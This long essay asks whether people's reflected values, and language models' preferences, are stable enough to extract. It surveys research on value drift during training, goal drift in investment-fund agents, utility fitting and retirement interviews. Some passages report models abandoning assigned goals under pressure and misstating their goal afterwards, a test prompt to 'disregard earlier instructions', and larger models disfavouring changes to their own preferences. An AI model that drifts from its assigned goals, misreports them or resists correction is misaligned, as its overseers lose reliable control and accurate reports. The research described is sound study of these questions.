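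Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, asks whether a society would converge on good values. It argues that only a narrow range of futures would be close to the best possible, but that this doesn't make such futures very unlikely. Few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, for example, but aeroplanes are common because engineers aimed at flight. The comparison is most encouraging for moral realists. An engineer can test whether a plane flies, but if there are no moral facts, it's less clear what would count as a successful test of someone's values.

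Moorhouse and MacAskill think that without such facts, people with diverse starting values are unlikely to converge on the very specific values needed for a near-best future. Their summary, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, sets a higher standard than date-invariance, because it concerns convergence that avoids major moral mistakes and motivates people to act. Date-invariance only requires one person's reflection to reach the same preferences from every starting date, whether or not those preferences are right. One person's values at different dates also usually have more in common than different people's values do. So someone who is pessimistic about convergence across society could still expect Nadia's reflection to give the same answer from each date.

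### The same facts in a different order

David Velleman argued in a 1988 paper on Brandt's definition that people can represent the same facts in different words, pictures or theories, and that each representation may arouse different desires. The person who refuses fish could study a table of statistics on food poisoning or watch a film of a family enjoying dinner by the sea. Both could be accurate, but perhaps only the film would remove the aversion. Brandt's definition doesn't specify which one to use.

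The order of the arguments can also matter. Suppose argument A moves the nobleman halfway from his current position to giving away all his land, and argument B halves the share he would give away. If he starts at a share of 0.5 and hears A first, he goes to 0.75 and then 0.375. If he hears B first, he goes to 0.25 and then 0.625.

Repeating the arguments would remove the effect of his starting point but not the effect of their order. If he hears A and then B in every round, his view at the end of each round approaches 1/3 wherever he started, and if he hears B and then A, it approaches 2/3. A designer could make the result independent of the date by fixing the order, but would then be choosing between 1/3 and 2/3 for him. If the designer instead let him use the order he would have chosen on the starting date, he might choose one order in March and the other in April.

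Some information could change what a person counts as an improvement. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that the novel would convert them too might regard it as brainwashing, but after reading it they would see it as a more compelling vision of life. If the definition requires the ideal person to have read everything, the altruist's ideal self is an egoist. Excluding the novel avoids this result, but only because whoever wrote the definition decided that altruism should be protected.

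### Could anyone be fully informed?

David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubts that one person could know what all their possible lives would be like. People may have to live a life to know what it is like, and the experience of some lives depends on not having experienced others. An Amish person's experience of their community is partly the experience of someone who has known nothing else, so someone who remembers many other lives couldn't have it. Sobel considers erasing this person's memory before each life and restoring all the memories at the end, but they would still have to compare experiences that may have seemed good only to someone living the life in question.

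Connie Rosati raised a related objection in 1995. How a fact affects someone depends on their personality and abilities, and a person would need very different abilities to absorb full information about every possible life. The resulting person might be so unlike the original that their preferences would have no clear authority for the original. Carlsmith illustrates this by imagining a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with intricate machines and patterns of light, for reasons it can't explain to him, and warns that choosing a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He can't tell whether it has discovered something precious or lost touch with what he cares about.

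A defender could reply that an adviser needs only the information relevant to the choice. That seems right for small decisions. Someone advising Nadia about dinner needs to have tried the curry and the soup, but not to have lived as an Amish farmer. The nobleman's adviser would need to know much more, including what it is like to be a peasant, a landlord and a man who has given away his inheritance. Someone would also have to decide which facts were relevant, and the young socialist and the older landowner might choose different ones.

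### Choosing how to reflect

Before anyone can reflect ideally, someone has to choose what ideal reflection involves. Carlsmith first looks for a procedure that is best for everybody and finds that full information is the most promising candidate. But someone who knew all the facts would still have to settle conflicts between their values. If the nobleman knew exactly what the land would mean to the peasants and to his own children, he would still need to decide how much weight to give each.

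A procedure can settle more of these conflicts if it requires empathy, calm or a particular balance between intuition and theory, but someone has to justify each requirement. One could let the person choose the requirements, and Yudkowsky does something like this by taking account of how people want the system to extrapolate them. The result then depends on the date again, because the nobleman might trust solitary thought in March and arguments with other radicals in April. Treating his current view of reflection as final would also protect it from criticism, even though he might change his mind about a method on finding that it would make him give up something he cherishes.

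Defining ideal reflection as the procedure that a person would choose after ideal reflection is circular. Some procedures would pass this test because they make the person approve of them. Carlsmith observes that if he could brainwash people into maximising paperclips, he could probably also make them regard the brainwashing as enlightenment. Extra checks don't solve this, because someone can always ask for more. If ten copies of a person thought about each step for a thousand years, someone could still ask why there weren't a hundred copies thinking for a billion.

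Yudkowsky thought that different reasonable starting designs might all lead to the same result, or to several results, each satisfactory by its own standards. He was willing to accept several, as long as humanity ended up somewhere good to live, but someone would still have to judge which places were good. Armstrong avoids some of these choices by using brief hypotheticals instead of long idealised reflection.

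Longer reflection also allows more time for drift. Suppose each step shifts x by a random amount, typically about 0.02. If nothing pulls x back, it will typically have moved by 0.2 after 100 steps, enough to turn 0.48 into 0.68 or 0.28. If each step of the nobleman's reflection instead replaces x with 0.5x + 0.3 and then adds the same kind of random shift, x typically settles within about 0.023 of 0.6. More reflection therefore does little harm when something keeps drawing a person towards the same view. Without that pull, even two attempts from the same date can end far apart, and the result depends on when reflection stops.

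### Partial agreement

Reflection might settle some questions and leave others open. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealised selves would want to maximise helium or eat as many bricks as they could. He thinks it could be reasonable to defer to them where they agree, even if they disagree about much else. An assistant could likewise defer to idealised selves from different dates where they agree, much as Bernheim and Rangel's rule uses only choices that don't conflict.

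Moorhouse and MacAskill see more promise in partial convergence combined with trade. People who care about different things could each give up what matters less to them in return for what matters more. They warn that threats and extortion could undo the gains. Trade is harder between one person's earlier and later selves, because the man of 50 can't give his younger self anything in return. An assistant could work out a bargain for both, but it would again have to compare one self's gains with the other's.

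Someone might defer to reflection as a bet. If reflection converges, people who ignored it will have missed the right answer. If it doesn't, one answer is as good as another, and people who deferred to it have lost nothing. A reader of Carlsmith's essay replied that this reasoning suits people whose values are still unsettled. People with firm convictions can lose something they care about by following a process whose outcome is partly arbitrary. The young nobleman could lose the land reform this way. If reflection did converge, its end point could serve as the privileged state θ* in one of Carroll and colleagues' objectives.

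### Preserving values and letting them grow

A single end point may also seem too rigid for people who want their values to keep developing. The economist Robin Hanson considered it acceptable, if not ideal, for our descendants' values to differ from ours, as ours differ from our ancestors'. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel expected human values to keep evolving alongside AI. Vladimir Nesov responds to both in *value deathism*, arguing that if future agents have different values, the future will be worse by our values than it could have been. Gradual change can lead to the same loss as sudden change, though it feels normal rather than alarming. Nesov compares people who accept this loss because it is hard to prevent to people who persuade themselves that death is good because they can't avoid it.

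If we judge the future by our present values, Nesov's conclusion is hard to dispute, since people who don't share our aims are unlikely to do as well by our standards as people who do. But our present values may include a wish to learn and change. One commenter on *value deathism* wanted to leave future decisions to people who had seen what the future was like. Another thought that ancestors who disapproved of lending at interest would change their minds if they saw how well loans work today. If so, following their considered values would mean allowing the loans.

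People on both sides of the dispute could welcome changes like this one. If every starting date led to the same end point, moral growth could be progress towards it, and a system could follow that end point without freezing anyone's present opinions. The harder cases are changes that the earlier person would still reject after reflection. Suppose each round of reflection moves the nobleman from x to 3x² − 2x³. If he starts at 0.48, he will end at 0. If grief for a friend moves him to 0.55 before he begins, he will end at 1 and may be grateful for the change. By the standards he would otherwise have reached, he has made a terrible mistake. Nesov's argument gives him a reason to guard against that shift, whereas someone with Hanson's attitude could accept it.

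The history of moral change doesn't show whether reflection converges, because people's values have been changed by wars, wealth and the deaths of people who disagreed, as well as by better arguments. Yudkowsky imagines Americans from 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but he thinks most of them would recoil from interracial marriage. He expects any good future to contain something that horrifies people today, so he hesitates to give the past a veto. He still considers appointing a Last Judge, a broad-minded person who would approve or reject the extrapolated outcome. That would make the date matter again, since a judge from 1800 might have rejected the world of 2000.

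Preserving values also requires control over the people who come later. Hanson has criticised people who worry about AI for seeking too much control over the values that steer the future. Carlsmith finds parts of that critique implausible but thinks the discomfort it identifies is real. If someone in 1800 had made their values permanent, many people today would consider it an injustice, even if that person had reflected carefully first.

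Carlsmith thinks people partly create their values by choosing, so they can treat facts about what they would want under ideal conditions as advice without being bound by them. He describes a friend who worried that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith thinks the friend could simply reject that self. If he is right, a procedure that tries to extract such a value before the person has chosen it may find nothing definite. A system could follow Yudkowsky's advice to keep options open, but some choices have deadlines, and waiting can be the worst option. Nadia's caterer needs her order by 5 June, and Taylor, who can't decide between cooking and teaching, would rather do either than remain undecided.

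## Do language models have preferences stable enough to extract?

So far we have looked at AI systems that try to work out what a person wants, but researchers also extract preferences from AI systems. They give a language model thousands of pairs of outcomes, ask it to choose one from each pair, and fit a utility function to its choices. They hope to use this function to predict what the model will do in untested situations. A stable result would describe a pattern in the model's output, but it wouldn't show that the model has experiences or interests, any more than a chess program's steady preference for queens over rooks does.

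A model's answers can change over three timescales. During training, developers repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. During a conversation or a long task, the weights stay the same, but the text the model responds to grows. When a developer releases a new version, it has different weights but often a similar name, so someone who asks "Claude" the same question in two different years may be questioning two different networks.

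A model's answers can change during a conversation even though its weights are fixed, because the weights only fix a rule for turning text into probabilities. Given everything in the conversation so far, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "curry" has a probability of 0.8 and "soup" 0.2, ten identical requests will produce "soup" about twice. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero removes most of the variation. But an earlier joke, a pasted document or a new instruction changes the probabilities themselves, so E(agent, t) becomes E(weights, text). The date itself has no effect, so the same weights and text would give the same probabilities in ten years.

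### Early in training

A chatbot starts as a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Developers fine-tune it on examples of good answers, then usually train it on comparisons between answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) put small Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through both stages and saved copies along the way. They gave each copy 550 questions on 11 topics, asking each question five times, and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral.

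Most of the change came early in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning the smaller Llama on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an older chatbot, raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38. That probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of training. Fine-tuning the same base model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15. Developers mostly use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so the views on immigration were a side effect.

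Bhatia and colleagues conclude that later training on comparisons usually changes little, but some of the changes they report are hard to call minimal. Training with SimPO on one popular dataset raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 0.27. They think the effect is usually small because the preferred and rejected answers in such datasets mostly take the same side. When they built comparisons whose answers took opposite sides, direct preference optimisation raised support for immigration by 0.53. PPO, a method that penalises departures from the fine-tuned model, barely changed that support.

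When preferences change during training, the release date is an easy target to choose, because users only deal with the released weights. But two models that give the same answers at release could still respond differently when a user pushes back. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares models that reached similar final preferences by different routes. In one test, a prompt tells the model to disregard earlier instructions and give the answer favoured by the group it had agreed with less. How often models complied with such prompts depended largely on the preference they had after the first stage of training.

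### Over a long task

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether AI agents keep to a goal they are given at the start. The agents ran a simulated investment fund. A system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, told them either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies they held. They then received news stories and emails that pushed them towards the other goal. The drift score is the share of its budget that an agent invests according to its original goal without this pressure, minus the share it invests that way under pressure. An agent whose share falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.2.

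GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku each ran with 20 random seeds. When the prompt stated the goal briefly, the models scored 0.51 to 0.93 if the goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 if it was low emissions. A more forceful prompt reduced the drift considerably.

Agents found it harder to return to their goal after temporarily pursuing the opposite one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of this, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs. When the researchers asked the agents at the end what their goal was, GPT-4o mini in the hardest setting usually named a goal close to the one it was supposed to have dropped, so someone who questioned it only then would have recorded the wrong goal.

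Length alone explained little of the drift. When the researchers replaced the temporary phase with one long message of repeated text, most scores fell. When they replaced the agent's own replies with random strings, scores rose with the number of such replies. This suggests that models copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant.

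*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test with GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, and found almost no drift over 30 steps. When these newer models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the same direction, and only the two GPT-5 models reliably returned to the original goal. In another test, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt from profit to low emissions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately.

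These experiments concern goals that a prompt assigns, and behaviour alone can't show what an agent prefers. An agent that gives in to emails about profit may drift from its assigned goal because it has a stable conditional preference, such as helping whoever is writing to it. Arike and colleagues found that pressure worked best when the messages appealed to being helpful, harmless or honest, which developers train models to be.

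Values that models express in conversation also weaken. In *Model vs. User* (2026), Llama and Qwen models expressed values strongly in their first reply and more mildly later, in line with the user's side of the conversation. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) describes an experiment in which the first message made models strongly benevolent or unbenevolent, and both settings drifted towards neutral over 100 turns. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier work in which LLaMA-2-70B, talking to itself, drifted significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds.

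*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) reports much more stability. When GPT-4o played invented people in a simulated society, only 1.9% of them changed their values by a strict standard and 0.8% by a lenient one. But the measure compares each character's first two conversations with its whole history, which includes those two, so a late change would have to outweigh the early conversations to count.

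### Asking the same model again

Lee (2026), in *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, gave eight models dilemmas between two values, such as security and personal freedom. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Mimo V2 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash Lite, GPT-5 Nano, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 35B, all run at temperature zero. On a retest with the same scenarios, they made the same choice 91.7% to 98.6% of the time. Lee also had each model write five stories around the same conflict. The models made the same choice in all five stories in only 57.4% to 69.2% of cases.

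Requiring five matching answers is strict, since even a fairly steady model will often change its answer at least once. If a model's answers to the five stories are independent, Lee's figures imply that the models departed from their usual answer about 7% to 11% of the time. That is towards the steadier end of the range for people in the kidney experiment, but those people judged the same patients each time, while the models were given a new story each time.

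The retest figures need some caution because the reported dates are hard to reconcile. Lee reports a gap of three to four weeks between the tests, but first used two of the models on 9 and 10 April 2026, and the paper is dated April 2026.

Results from other repeated tests vary widely by model. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) had models answer questionnaires as 30 invented respondents, 20 times over. On a scale where 1 is perfect reliability, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.52, while GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.7 Plus scored 0.93. Of 31 models, 23 matched or beat the human reference figure of 0.78. These scores measure how consistently a model plays a character, which may differ from how consistently it answers as itself.

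Averages also hide changes in single answers. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), 50 models answered three questionnaire items twice with identical prompts, and gave the same answer both times in 70.5% of cases. But when the researchers averaged each model's answers over 35 other repeated items, the two sets of averages correlated at 0.915.

### Does one ranking fit the choices?

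The strongest claim for stable preferences comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and required a choice of A or B. They then fitted a model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and random variation with variance σ²(x):

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

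where Φ converts a gap on a bell curve into a probability. The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, preferences ran in a cycle in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes. Coin flips would produce cycles 25% of the time. In open-ended questions, the largest models picked the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to choose between $1,000 now and various sums paid up to five years later. It discounted later payments hyperbolically, so its ranking of two payments could reverse if the prompt moved both dates closer to the present.

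Averaging over two orders of presentation also hides some inconsistency. Mazeika and colleagues show each pair in both orders and add up the choices, so a model that always picks the first option looks indifferent. In tests of 30 models on now-or-later choices, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports order bias so severe that swapping the options left the choice unchanged less than 10% of the time. Coin flips would give the same choice half the time, so a rate below 10% means the model is choosing mostly by position. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) found that most models were acceptably consistent across alternative versions of tests on sexism, racism and morality, but had trouble staying consistent when the answer options appeared in reverse order.

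Forced choices can also make a model's preferences look more definite than they are. When *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends", the models gave one of those answers to 48.2% to 100% of direct questions about their preferences.

A defender of *Utility Engineering* could reply that these effects average out and leave a ranking that predicts new choices. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) supports this for seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Rankings fitted to some of their choices predicted 94.4% of the rest. But the paper also reports a gap between these rankings and the models' behaviour, so they may predict answers without predicting actions.

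Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, argue that a single ranking can be the wrong description even when it fits fairly well. Suppose a model has three coherent rankings and draws on one of them at random for each answer:

- curry, pasta, soup
- pasta, soup, curry
- soup, curry, pasta

Suppose a model is equally likely to use each of three rankings, listed from best to worst: curry, pasta, soup; pasta, soup, curry; or soup, curry, pasta. It will choose curry over pasta, pasta over soup and soup over curry, each two-thirds of the time. These combined choices form a cycle, although none of the rankings does.

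If a model has a single ranking and its choices vary only through noise, then whenever it picks A over B and B over C at least half the time, it should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Chawla and colleagues tested this rule on seven open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), using moral dilemmas, jokes, city populations and the half-lives of atoms. Nearly every combination of model and task broke the rule more than random noise would explain, even when the researchers held the wording and order constant. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, yet it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

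A mixture of several rankings often predicted a model's new choices better than a single ranking did. Gemma 4 31B needed one ranking for the moral dilemmas and about three for jokes. OLMo 3 7B needed almost five for city populations. Which city is bigger is a question of fact, so some of the extra rankings may reflect confused knowledge instead of competing values. Chawla and colleagues claim only that models behave as if they had several rankings, not that their networks contain them.

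These results don't necessarily contradict *Utility Engineering*. Chawla and colleagues had models with 7 to 35 billion parameters compare items of the same kind, while the lowest cycle rates in *Utility Engineering* came from the largest models and a much more varied set of outcomes.

### Which copy should answer?

One set of weights may be running in thousands of conversations at once. A copy helping with a school essay may rank two outcomes differently from a copy helping with a Reddit post, so fixing the date doesn't determine which ranking to use.

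*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) measured how preferences vary with context in Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It applied the *Utility Engineering* approach to 50 outcomes. The models made their choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The broad order of outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank by a statistically significant amount between at least two contexts.

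The sizes of the utilities changed more. Trhlik and colleagues set "no change" at zero in every context, so under the test for date-invariance, equivalent utilities could differ only by a positive multiplier. Dividing one outcome's utility by another's cancels the multiplier, so these ratios should be the same in every context. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio was 2.47 times the smallest. Some pairs varied far more, but small errors can change a ratio greatly when its denominator is close to zero, so the median is more informative than the extremes.

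Some of the changes concerned safety. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other contexts.

Random variation is unlikely to explain most of these differences. In a related experiment, Llama 3.3 70B ranked countries by qualities such as culture and democracy. Changing the task made a significant difference in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for rewording the question and 5% for changing the temperature.

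It is less clear that the model's preferences changed, because Trhlik and colleagues couldn't separate a change in preference from a change in what the model inferred the user expected. A ghostwriter might also express different opinions in a newspaper and a video blog without changing their own.

The answer a model gives without a task is not an obvious choice for its real preference either, since the context with no task differed most from the others, apart from Reddit. Averaging across contexts requires choosing a weight for each, and if a developer weights them by usage, the result will change when users take up different tasks. Keeping only the rankings that hold in every context, as Bernheim and Rangel's rule does for people, would probably preserve the broad order but leave many closer comparisons undecided.

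### New versions and exit interviews

There is less evidence about what happens when one version replaces another. Chawla and colleagues tested two generations of Gemma on the moral dilemmas, and the older model needed about two rankings while the newer one needed one. But the newer model was also more than twice the size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new release. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar utilities, which suggests that a replacement might keep much of the broad order of preferences. They also found that larger models gave lower ratings to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed, though they don't claim this shows that present models actively resist such changes.

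Some developers now ask models about their preferences directly. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promises to add to its assessments before release by interviewing models when it retires them and recording any preferences about how it develops and uses future models. It doesn't commit to acting on those preferences. In a pilot interview before its retirement, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave generally neutral answers about being retired. It also asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and give more support to users attached to particular models, and Anthropic did some of both.

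An assessment before release records the finished model's answers in situations that the developer sets up. A retirement interview records its answers after months or years of service. If the developer hasn't retrained the model in between, the weights are the same on both dates. The model won't remember its conversations with users unless someone includes them in the prompt, so a difference between the two sets of answers would come from chance or from what the interviewers said. Trhlik and colleagues cite Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview as evidence that a model's choices can change substantially depending on who asks and how.

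Claude Opus 3, released in March 2024, was the first model to go through the full process. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, interviewers told it about its deployment and how users had responded. It expressed interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works" outside conversations with users. Anthropic suggested a blog, and the model agreed. After retiring it on 5 January 2026, the company set up the blog and kept the model available to paying users.

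The interviewers proposed the blog, so the interview may have helped to create Opus 3's preference for one. Anthropic acknowledges that the context, a model's trust in the company and its confidence that the interview is genuine can all bias its answers. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its released models for as long as the company exists, so its researchers could still find out how much the conversation influenced the answer, which would be impossible with a person. They could start again from the same weights, vary what the interviewers say and count how often Opus 3's answers include a request for somewhere to publish before anyone suggests it.
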